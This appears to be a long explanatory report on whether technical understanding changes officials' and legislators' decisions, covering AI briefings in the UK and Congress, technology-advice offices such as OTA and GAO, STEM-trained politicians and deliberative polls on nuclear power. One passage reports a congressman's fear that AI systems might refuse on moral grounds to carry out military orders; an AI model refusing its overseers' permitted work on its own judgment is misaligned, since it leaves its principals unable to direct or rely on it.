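In a separate experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood program would raise test scores and then saw the result of a real study. On average, their estimates moved toward the result. They showed little sign of favoring results that confirmed their earlier estimates, or good news over bad, whereas Vivalt and Coville found that development professionals responded more to good news. The officials changed their estimates more in response to larger studies than smaller ones, though probably less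 than Bayes' rule would require. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

Brazilian mayors can introduce reminder letters on their own authority. The letters cost little, and no party campaigns against them. A rule that restricts a technology usually needs a majority and imposes costs on a company that will object, so better information may have a much smaller effect on decisions about such rules.

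### Testimony at public hearings

Legislators rarely report that expert evidence changes their votes. In a 2015 paper, Sarah Moreland-Russell and colleagues reported a survey of 862 US state legislators about testimony, the statements that experts, campaigners and members of the public make to legislative committees. Only 6% said testimony changes their vote.

People often misjudge what influenced them, and politicians have an extra reason not to admit that someone changed their mind. But the legislators may be roughly right, since the Danish experiments on justification suggest that a public hearing is a bad setting for changing experienced politicians' minds. Testimony could also lead a committee to amend a bill without changing how anyone votes on it.

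### Getting legislators' attention on AI

There is much less research on AI briefings. In a late 2021 experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy, randomly assigning some to receive a story and others to receive expert information. The stories engaged legislators as much as the expert information did.

The experiment counted an office as "engaged" if it clicked on links or attended an online event. It did not measure beliefs about AI before or afterwards, so it does not show how much an office learned after a story or statistics prompted it to click. The result is useful mainly for writing invitations, since it shows that expert information was not especially effective at getting busy offices to pay attention.

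### Briefings on superintelligence in the UK

The largest set of AI briefings with published results comes from ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the group's meetings with members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025.

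The advocate's impression was that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff seemed to know slightly more but had little time to study the subject. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. The advocate did not test anyone's knowledge, but these impressions are consistent with the survey in which half of local US officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

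At the meetings, ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Parliamentary staff had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, about a third of the parliamentarians who had met ControlAI had signed.

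According to an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by lgonza, the statement had 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, 93 of them from the UK Parliament. The post reports that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign when ControlAI briefed them signed the statement. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, so at most about 80 signatures can have come from successful briefings. The other signatories signed by email or before their meetings started.

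These figures show that many politicians will take a public position on an unfamiliar risk soon after a 45-minute meeting. They are weak evidence that the briefings caused politicians to do so, because there was no control group. During the same months, AI improved quickly and fake sexual images became a political issue. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives both as reasons for parliamentarians' growing interest. Those who accepted an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI were probably more worried than those who ignored it. The person who gave the briefing also asked for the signature right afterward, which makes refusing more awkward.

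The later figures come from members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They declare this conflict of interest, and much of their data came from ControlAI itself. They compare the campaign favorably with eight others, including campaigns on climate change and a referendum on leaving the European Union, but the news could still account for much of a fast campaign's speed. ControlAI could get better evidence cheaply by approaching parliamentarians in random order and comparing what those already approached say in debates with what those still waiting say.

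García Martínez explained to the parliamentarians that AI is "grown, not built": developers train a system on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules line by line, so they often cannot tell why it behaves as it does. This is technical understanding, but only a small amount.

The case for an extinction risk relied more on famous names. García Martínez found that making the claim directly invited skepticism, but parliamentarians took it seriously when they saw a list of signatories that included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some noticed Bill Gates on the list. A legislator persuaded this way has learned what certain experts think about a question on which experts disagree widely, so the legislator's signature cannot count as convergence toward an expert view.

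*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a small study of an audience at Harvard University, suggests that people's responses to such an event depend on what they already know. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among the few self-described experts, the only changes were downward. The audience as a whole also became more confident, including people whose estimates had not changed. The study did not involve officials, but it suggests that confidence after a briefing should not be taken as proof of learning.

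The campaign spread in a way that resembles Zelizer's results on officemates. García Martínez reports slow growth until about 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, and members found it easier to join people they trusted. García Martínez also noticed little difference between the parties, which makes sense because few members had a position on the issue to defend.

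### From signatures to bills

Some signatories went on to propose legislation. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems shut down in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the group's input. On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

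In less than two years, the proposal went from binding regulation to a ban. ControlAI changed its own request during the same period, and by February 2026 its briefings focused more directly on the case for a prohibition. Parliamentarians may have adopted the group's preferred policy along with its account of the danger, so the shift does not by itself show that understanding changes which policy officials choose.

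The ministers who rejected the ban had heard far more from the AI industry and its supporters than from ControlAI. According to the post co-written by lgonza, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Backbenchers and ministers also have different jobs and incentives, so this does not show that the meetings decided the government's position. But it does mean that ministers are not an uninformed group to compare with briefed backbenchers.

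### Demonstrations and warnings in 2026

A demonstration lets officials see what a technology can do without relying on an expert's word. In spring 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected customers because it appeared able to break into secure computer systems. Many members brought this up at a congressional roundtable on April 16, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction.

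The members heard the same experts but raised different issues. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that AI systems might refuse on moral grounds to let the US military use lethal force. Eric Burlison, also a Republican, wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI companies. One expert said that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should fund serious safety research.

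In June, Anthropic gave a closed-door demonstration to Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee. The News International's *It's scary* (2026) reports that Mythos, on the company's instructions, broke into a banking system through a security weakness and took money out of accounts. It then found the weakness again and fixed it. Garbarino called the demonstration "scary". Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) adds that he thought most of his colleagues did not grasp the implications.

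Such a demonstration is stronger evidence of what a system can do than a company's statement, because it is harder to fake. It reveals less about how likely the harm is, which also depends on how well real banks defend themselves, who can get access to the model, and whether defenders fix flaws before criminals find them. An official may therefore come away frightened by how severe the harm could be, having learned almost nothing about how likely it is.

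The company also chose what to show. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reports the view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI are pure hype, and that the company is presenting itself as more responsible than its rivals. A legislator who believes this will discount the warnings, but will probably be less skeptical of something they watched happen, and less skeptical still if an independent evaluator ran the test.

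The strongest reaction in Congress came in September, after public warnings rather than a briefing. Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes widespread alarm. Lawmakers called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders then arranged a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for the following week, as Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. Because the alarm came before the briefing, anyone who later found that the senators who attended were especially worried could easily mistake a cause of the briefing for its effect.

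Greater concern did not produce agreement on a law. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found lawmakers still divided over what to do, although the parties were holding talks in the Senate. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that by late October lawmakers had begun to treat AI company leaders as a political liability. That is a problem for efforts to help officials understand the newest systems, because often only the companies that build them can demonstrate them.

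## Technical staff, advice offices and scientifically trained officials

If only the company that built an AI system can demonstrate it, legislators need someone who can check what the company tells them. Few legislators could do this themselves, but a legislature can act on technical knowledge its members lack if it employs people who have it or knows whom to ask.

### What staff do with technical information

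Suppose a committee is writing a bill on police use of facial recognition and receives 60 submissions. Staff first filter them, and notice that a dozen rely on the same small test. They then put the technical findings in the rest into plain terms. An engineer's report gives a false match rate of 0.1%, and a staff member explains that in a station with 50,000 passengers a day, the system would wrongly flag about 50 people daily. The members need to understand that figure, but not how the software compares faces. Finally, staff draft the bill. A requirement that systems be "accurate" would be hard to enforce, so they have to specify who runs the test, on which faces, and how many errors are too many.

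Drafting can be the hardest of these steps. The Idaho bill on pretrial algorithms lost its original requirement partly because nobody could say how to prove that an algorithm was free of bias.

Members also depend on their staff's judgment. In 2019, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes reported that senior staff in the US Congress often misjudged what their constituents wanted, and that staff who relied more on business groups for information tended to be less accurate. The study was about public opinion, but a staff member who learns about a technology mainly from the industry that sells it could easily pass on a similar slant.

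### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. The management researchers Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term in 1990 to explain why companies that do their own research are better at using other people's. Someone who knows nothing about a field can't tell which new findings matter.

Tudor and Warner (2019) argue in *The Congressional Futures Office* that Congress has plenty of expertise available but too little capacity to use it. In 2017, members and staff opened reports and other products from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research department, more than 658,000 times. Yet between 1985 and 2015, committee staff fell by 35%, and the science committees lost 42% of theirs. House hearings fell from about 6,000 a year in the 1970s to 2,000 in 2014.

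If this diagnosis is right, sending Congress more reports will achieve little unless someone there has time to read them. The trial in which researchers first asked congressional offices what they needed to know is consistent with this diagnosis. But Tudor and Warner were arguing for a new advice office, and falling staff numbers are not evidence that Congress misjudged any particular technology.

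### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, finds that Congress created it mainly to get advice independent of the president's departments. In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money.

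Some opponents feared that assessing technology would lead to regulating it. Critics called the idea "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told a House subcommittee that nobody could predict a technology's effects well enough for assessment to be useful, and that charging polluters a fee would work better. The bill's sponsor, Emilio Daddario, denied that assessment was regulation in disguise, and he and his colleagues began to present the office mainly as a source of information.

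OTA produced about 750 assessments and other papers, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service. Committee chairs, OTA's board and its director could request studies, but individual members of Congress could not. A chair could also make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, plus the director, who had no vote.

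For a typical study, staff assembled an advisory panel of specialists, company representatives and campaigners, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The board then decided whether to release the report. The report set out several possible policies and the likely effects of each, but did not recommend one to Congress.

One reason for offering options was that many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted this approach with that of the National Academies, whose expert committees usually try to agree on a recommendation. Offering options also left Congress to make value judgments, such as whether a safety standard was worth its cost.

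The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA stayed neutral in order to survive. A president's adviser has one boss and can prosper through loyalty, but OTA worked for committees whose members disagreed with each other. Any group of them might one day control its budget, so appearing to favor one side was dangerous. A 1980 book by the journalist Donald Lambro did accuse OTA of concentrating on Senator Edward Kennedy's favorite issues and agreeing with his views.

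A report that recommends no policy still reflects values. Richard Sclove, a critic of OTA's approach, pointed out that someone has to decide which effects to study and how to frame the question. A report on nuclear power that compares only the cost of electricity will give a different impression from one that also covers accidents, even if every number in both is correct.

### Lie detectors and missile defense

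OTA's 1983 report on polygraph (lie detector) tests is a good case for tracing influence because Congress later passed a law on them. The Reagan administration wanted to test more government employees with access to secrets. OTA reviewed the research and found some evidence that polygraphs detect lying in investigations of specific crimes, though with significant error rates, but very little evidence that they work for screening large numbers of employees or job applicants.

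The difference matters even if the test is equally accurate in both settings. Suppose it catches 90% of liars and wrongly fails 10% of honest people. The figures below are invented.

| | People tested | Guilty | Guilty who fail | Innocent who fail | Share of failures who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft investigation | 40 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Screening of all staff | 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

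The administration suspended its plan in early 1984, after objections in Congress. In 1988, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from screening workers or applicants with lie detectors. The law still allowed tests in some investigations of specific losses, such as thefts. This distinction between screening and investigation roughly matched the evidence, though a blanket ban would have been simpler to write.

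OTA deserves only part of the credit for the law. Supporters cited its report, but labor unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned against the tests for years, and many states already restricted them. Congress also exempted government employers, although OTA's doubts about screening applied equally to them. The report probably gave opponents of screening a stronger argument and may have influenced the law's wording. Nobody measured whether it changed any member's view of how reliable the tests were.

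In 1983, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 study for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of OTA of trying to discredit the program, and experts from the program and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defense.

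The study did not stop the program, which Congress kept funding, though with less money than Reagan requested. Its clearest effect may have been on OTA's reputation. Senator Jesse Helms was still complaining in 1988 that OTA was obsessed with proving the president wrong. The study contained no recommendation, but once a president has promised that a technology will work, a finding that it probably won't is politically damaging, even if unintended.

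### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. The next year they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had reached about $21 million a year. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for that funding, said that OTA had good, solid professionals but duplicated the work of other agencies. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that one of those agencies, the General Accounting Office, consisted of auditors and accountants, not scientists. An attempt to keep a smaller version of OTA inside the Congressional Research Service failed.

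Bimber attributed the closure mainly to the new majority's wish to show that Congress was cutting its own budget, and Packard's praise supports this. Allegations of bias probably did more to prevent OTA's return. According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, the belief that the office had been biased was the main reason Republicans opposed reviving it. The 1972 law that created OTA is still in force, but Congress has not funded the office since it closed. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

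OTA was also less useful to most members than its reputation suggests. By the early 1990s, a typical assessment took 18 months and cost $500,000 in direct expenses. Tudor and Warner note that about a quarter of its studies were for committees chaired by members of OTA's own board. A member outside this group who needed advice for a vote the following week would have lost little when the office closed. OTA's neutrality had given neither party a strong reason to attack or defend it.

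### The Government Accountability Office

The General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later took over some of OTA's work. It is mainly an auditor, and published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it created a technology team and announced plans to expand the team from 49 analysts to 140. GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* now lists engineers, biologists and data scientists among the team's staff. Like OTA, the team usually offers policy options.

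Tudor and Warner doubted from the start that this would be enough. A Senate staff member working on facial recognition told them that GAO had agreed to do a study but would need six to eight months just to staff it, so the staff member was doing the research alone. GAO has since added quicker services, including two-page summaries of new technologies and direct consultations. Its head at the time, Dodaro (2025), told the Senate that the team had given more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes him saying that GAO had tripled its science and technology capacity since 2019.

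In 2025, GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects, along with policy options, and it has held sessions for congressional staff on AI and data privacy. In *Fiscal Year 2027*, a statement to a House subcommittee, GAO's acting head also promises to use AI more in the agency's own audits (Brown, 2026). That could speed up GAO's reports, but it would not necessarily help the agency advise Congress on how dangerous a new AI model is.

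The agency's budget has been uncertain in 2026. On April 30, a congressional subcommittee approved a bill that would have cut its funding by $200 million, or about a quarter. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, said in its letter *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* that the cut would eliminate 1,000 jobs. In *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, Heller (2026) reported in November on a bill that would instead raise GAO's funding by nearly 6%. GAO had requested about that much, but calculated that it would still have 4% fewer staff than in fiscal year 2026 because costs have risen.

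GAO measures its success mostly in money. Brown's statement credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2025, and gives examples such as stopping payments to people who have died. The statement also reports that GAO gave members technical assistance more than 640 times, including 218 times on government spending law. These figures show that Congress and federal agencies use GAO's work, but they do not measure whether a member who reads an AI assessment judges the risks of AI any better.

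### The UK's parliamentary office

Unlike OTA, the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, mainly produces briefings of about four pages, called POSTnotes. These usually summarize existing research and make no recommendations, and outside specialists review them before publication. A four-page summary is easier to finish before a vote than an 18-month study, but has less room for original analysis.

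The most detailed evaluation is *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017) by Caroline Kenny and colleagues, some of whom worked at POST. They asked members and parliamentary staff how they used research and what made it seem credible and useful. The study relied on these accounts and did not compare members' estimates of any risk before and after they read a briefing. In 2023, Parliament also began bringing in part-time academic advisers on particular subjects, including AI and digital technology.

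### Legislative capacity and the content of laws

Research on legislative capacity covers far more laws than the history of any one advice office does. Researchers usually measure capacity by legislators' pay, staff and days in session, then compare what legislatures with different levels of capacity do.

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan used the length of laws on the same subject as a measure of their detail. One of their comparisons covered US state laws on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Legislatures tended to write longer laws when they were in conflict with the executive branch and had the capacity to write detailed instructions. A legislature with less capacity has to leave more to the agency that carries out the law. A longer law is not necessarily better, because leaving decisions to the agency may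 be sensible if it employs the experts.

Capacity may also help legislatures learn from one another. In 2014, Shipan and Craig Volden studied laws that US states passed between 1991 and 2006 to keep tobacco from young people. States were more likely to copy states that had succeeded in limiting youth smoking, especially where the legislature was more professional or local governments had already tried such rules. A state can learn this way about a new technology only after another state has regulated it and had time to see results.

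Legislatures with less capacity may depend more on outsiders to write their bills. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, distributes ready-made "model bills". Hertel-Fernandez found in a 2014 paper that legislators relied more on these bills in states that gave them less time, staff and pay. States with weak legislatures also differ in other ways, so adding staff might not reduce reliance on model bills as much as the comparison suggests. But limited capacity is a plausible cause, because a part-time legislator without staff has few other ways to get a finished bill.

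None of these three studies measured how dangerous legislators considered a technology. Suppose a state hires two engineers, who replace a manufacturer's model bill on delivery drones with their own. The law could become much stricter about battery fires even if every legislator rated the danger the same as before. That would be consistent with the hypothesis that understanding mainly changes the rules officials choose, but the studies don't test it directly because they measured the length or origin of laws, not whether legislators preferred a license to a ban.

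### Which research each party cites

Better-staffed committees might still use research selectively. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined about 49,000 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,000 documents from think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely as those from Republican-controlled committees to cite scientific papers. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely as right-leaning ones to cite them.

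The two sides also cited different papers. The table compares the share of papers that both sides cited with the share we would expect if party made no difference.

| Papers with at least two citations | Cited by both sides | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | 31% | 59% |
| Think tanks | 21% | 51% |

Different priorities explain only part of this. Furnas and colleagues paired documents with almost identical titles and found similarly little overlap in their citations. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains from a higher wage, while the right-leaning one cited research mostly on lost jobs. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. Even if both think tanks reported their papers accurately, a legislator who read only one of the documents would have missed half of the question.

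When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents cited an average of 196 more papers over the next two years. Many members stay on a committee after such a change, so their knowledge of science is unlikely to have changed much. But the majority party sets the agenda and invites most of the witnesses, whose written statements count among the documents. The increase was therefore probably due more to the change in control than to members' understanding of science.

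Trust may be part of the explanation too. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around US government, such as congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44% trusted them completely. Among Republicans, the figures were 64% and 10%. As in the reactor example, the same technical briefing could therefore affect the two parties' staff differently even if both fully understood it.

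Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that the overlap between the papers the two parties cite depends on the field. In energy research and economics, papers cited by both parties were about half as common as they would be if party made no difference. In computer science, they were only 20% to 25% as common. The congressional documents end at the start of 2021, before most members had paid much attention to AI, so the parties may now share more or fewer sources on it.

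Citations are also a poor measure of what committee members believe. A committee may cite a paper because it changed members' minds or because it supports what they had already decided. The study shows that the parties argue from different evidence, but not that reading the evidence made their risk judgments diverge.

### Scientists in parliament

A legislature can also gain technical knowledge when voters elect people who already have it, but such members are rare. Of the 541 members of the UK House of Commons with degrees in 2015–2017, 93 had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

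In *Do we need more scientists in Parliament?*, Goodwin describes a direct test based on 20 votes on the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 2008, which allowed some new techniques with human embryos and banned or restricted others. Of the 649 MPs who could vote, 54 had a science degree or had worked in a scientific, technical or medical job. After accounting for party, these 54 voted no differently from the rest, even when the parties let members vote freely. They were no more likely than other MPs to oppose limits on research.

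With only 54 such MPs, the study could have missed a small difference. Also, much of the dispute over embryo research is about the moral status of an embryo, which a chemistry degree does little to settle. A vote on whether a chemical causes cancer would better test whether scientific training changes risk judgments.

Goodwin adds that scientifically trained MPs had examined the proposals closely in committee before the votes, and that other members may have followed the committee's lead. If so, the trained MPs' knowledge could have influenced everyone's vote without making the groups vote differently. Charles Mosher, a US congressman who served on a science subcommittee in the 1960s, described a similar contribution from his colleague Weston Vivian, who had a doctorate and a background in engineering. Mosher called the way Vivian could question expert witnesses "a revelation".

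Scientific training may also affect which subjects members take up. Myers and Coffé, in *MPs with both an educational and occupational background in STEM* (2021), studied bills that UK MPs proposed on their own initiative. MPs with a STEM background were no more likely than others to propose at least one bill on a STEM subject. But those with both a STEM degree and STEM work experience devoted about 35% of their proposals to such subjects, compared with 25% for members without that background. The difference appeared only in bills they cosponsored, not in those they presented themselves. Myers and Coffé suggest that colleagues may recruit these MPs to make a bill look more expert.

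### Science-trained mayors during Covid-19

Places that elect engineers may differ from places that don't, but researchers can get around this problem by studying close elections. If an engineer narrowly beats a lawyer in one town and narrowly loses to one in another, the two towns are probably similar in most respects, and luck largely decided which one got the engineer.

*When Science Strikes Back* (Dos Passos and Cubillos, 2023) used this method in 98 Brazilian municipalities where one of the two leading candidates for mayor in 2016 had a STEM degree and STEM work experience. Most of these candidates were engineers, and the study did not count doctors as STEM candidates. It compared deaths from Covid-19 and similar illnesses between March and November 2020, and how many of five protective measures, such as compulsory masks, each mayor had adopted.

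| | Other mayors | STEM mayors | Estimated effect in close races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 80 | 95 | −103 |
| Measures adopted, out of five | 3.7 | 3.5 | +2.2 |

The first two columns are plain averages for all the municipalities, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. The last column is the study's estimate for towns where the election was nearly tied. It implies that STEM mayors prevented more deaths than the average town suffered, and that they adopted 2.2 more measures than mayors in close races who already averaged 3.9 of the five. It is hard to believe that effects this large are typical.

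The likely reason is that so few races were close. The estimate for deaths relies on about 35 municipalities and the one for measures on about 22. The margin of error for deaths is roughly 80 per 100,000, so the true effect could be as small as 25 fewer deaths per 100,000. That would still be a large benefit, but the study is stronger evidence that STEM mayors did somewhat better than it is of the size of the difference.

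General education may matter as much as scientific training. *The Demographic Impact of Leadership* (Mattioli, Minello and Nannicini, 2025) applied the same method to Italian mayors with and without a college degree in any subject. In the first wave of the pandemic, towns that narrowly elected a graduate had a 65% lower rate of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year). There was no detectable difference in the second wave, probably because national and regional governments had taken over more decisions and mayors' policies had become more alike.

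However, Bastos and Sanchez (2024), in *The effects of educated leaders on policy and politics*, estimated that more educated mayors in Brazil reduced local economic growth and worsened children's health.

All of these comparisons are limited because luck decides who wins a close race but not who studied engineering. Engineers who run for mayor may also be more cautious or better organized than their opponents, and may have been so before college. The studies therefore estimate the effect of electing that kind of person, which may differ from the effect of teaching engineering to a sitting mayor.

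These mayors were deciding on masks and bans on gatherings, which were old measures, not a new technology like the nuclear power that Jimmy Carter and Angela Merkel had to decide about. A civil engineer who imposed these measures was mostly following epidemiologists' advice. The Italian result may still be relevant to officials who face a new technology before national rules exist, since the mayor's background seemed to matter only while there was little guidance.

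## Deliberative polls on nuclear power in South Korea and Japan

When officials commission an ordinary survey about a technology, many respondents will hardly have thought about the subject. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample, which can include hundreds of people, before and after they study balanced material, question experts and discuss what they have learned, so it can track how their judgments change. Japan's government ran one on nuclear power in 2012, and South Korea's ran one in 2017. Participants in both countries learned more about energy, but the Japanese became more supportive of abolishing nuclear power, while the Koreans voted to finish building two reactors.

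### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin developed deliberative polling, which organizers first used in Britain in 1994. *Deliberative Poll on Energy and Environmental Options*, the official report by the executive committee of Japan's 2012 poll, describes the usual steps. Organizers survey a random sample and invite the respondents to a meeting. Specialists with different views comment on a booklet that sets out the competing positions, and organizers then mail it to the people who accepted the invitation. At the meeting, participants answer the survey again. They then discuss the issue in groups of about 15, each led by a moderator who must not express an opinion, and each group writes a question for a panel of experts. After two or more rounds of discussion and questions, participants answer the survey a final time. They do not have to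 reach agreement.

Comparing the last two surveys shows what changed during the meeting, but not whether the experts, the discussion or being among strangers caused the change. Changes between the first survey and the one on arrival are even harder to explain, because people also read things other than the booklet in those weeks. In the summer of Japan's poll, protesters gathered every Friday outside the prime minister's office. White (2015) reports in *Japan’s 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* that organizers put the crowds at around 100,000.

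Neither government's poll had a control group of similar people who stayed at home and answered the same surveys. Such a group would help separate the effect of the meeting from the effect of the news, and Fishkin called one desirable in *Why deliberative polling?* in the Korea JoongAng Daily. People selected at random can also decline to attend. Japan's organizers surveyed 6,849 people by phone, and 285 took part in the meeting, two-thirds of them men.

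### South Korea's unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and stop work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The reactors were 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After an outcry over the wasted money and lost jobs, Moon agreed to hold a deliberative poll and follow its result. Participedia, an online catalog of public participation projects, describes the poll.

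A committee surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 of those willing to take part, matched to the wider sample by age, sex and initial opinion. The 471 who completed the process had about a month to prepare. Their 70-page source book had two chapters by the committee and one by each side of the dispute. Half of the copies had the two sides' chapters in the opposite order, so that neither side always came last. Participants also had 11 online lectures, ten of them from the two sides. They then spent three days together in October.

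The committee had experts check the numbers in the source book, but not the arguments. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), a professional body, complained in a press release that supporters of the reactors had objected to 19 passages in the opponents' chapter and the opponents had left 12 of them unchanged. The opponents had accepted two of the other objections and printed five as notes.

Checking the numbers could not settle whether the reactors were safe from earthquakes. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), the company building them said that they were earthquake-resistant and that it had surveyed the ground thoroughly. An environmental group replied that the design could withstand a magnitude of 6.9, but that the country could have an earthquake as strong as 7.5. Even if both figures were correct, participants would still have to judge how likely an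 earthquake above 6.9 was near the plant.

The committee's tests suggest that participants learned a lot. On average, they answered about three of eight factual questions correctly at the orientation in September and about six at the end. The table shows the committee's figures for participants' opinions. The second survey had no question about whether to finish the reactors. The last row is calculated from the others.

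| | First survey | Third survey, before the forum | Fourth survey, after the forum | Final choice, no "undecided" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| Cancel them | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% | – |
| "Finish" among those who had decided | 57% | 59% | 59% | 59.5% |

The main effect of the process was that undecided people made up their minds. Support for the reactors rose, but support for canceling them rose too, by 13 points. The people who had been undecided split in nearly the same proportions as everyone else, so the balance among people with an opinion hardly changed from the first survey to the last. In *A Warm Welcome for the Recommendation on Shin-Kori 5 and 6*, the pro-nuclear Citizens' Coalition to Save Nuclear Power (2017) nonetheless took the rising support for the reactors as a lesson in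 the importance of accurate information.

In the last survey, 53.2% of participants favored reducing nuclear power in the long run, 35.5% favored keeping it at its current level and 9.7% favored expanding it, Power Magazine reports. The share favoring a reduction had been about 39% in the first survey. At least one participant in eight must have wanted both to finish these two reactors and to have less nuclear power overall, because the majorities for these two positions add up to 112.7%.

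### A wider political gap

Studies of the Korean poll seem to disagree about whether learning changed participants' views. Chung (2020), in *Public deliberation on the national nuclear energy policy in Korea*, found that most participants kept their initial opinion and judged the issue by their values, especially their political ideology, though they became more sympathetic to the other side's views. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (Applied Energy, 2020) found that learning through deliberation deepened political divides, and that the role of learning depended on which way a person's opinion moved.

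These findings are compatible with each other and with the rise in support for finishing the reactors. South Korean conservatives tend to favor nuclear power more than progressives do. Suppose half of each camp starts out undecided, nobody who has an opinion changes it, and the undecided then split in the same proportions as the rest of their camp. The figures below are invented.

| | Finish, before | Cancel, before | Undecided, before | Finish, after | Cancel, after |
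|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 40% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Progressives | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Average support for finishing the reactors doubles from 30% to 60%, and the gap between the camps doubles from 20 points to 40, even though nobody has become more extreme or rejected a fact. In surveys of the general public, partisans who know more science disagree more about climate change. The same process could partly explain this if people who know little science are more often unsure.

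This does not rule out directional reasoning. Undecided conservatives may have looked for reasons to agree with other conservatives, or they may have already cared more about cheap electricity and learned which choice would provide it. The link between learning and division is also only a correlation, because researchers did not randomly assign who would learn more.

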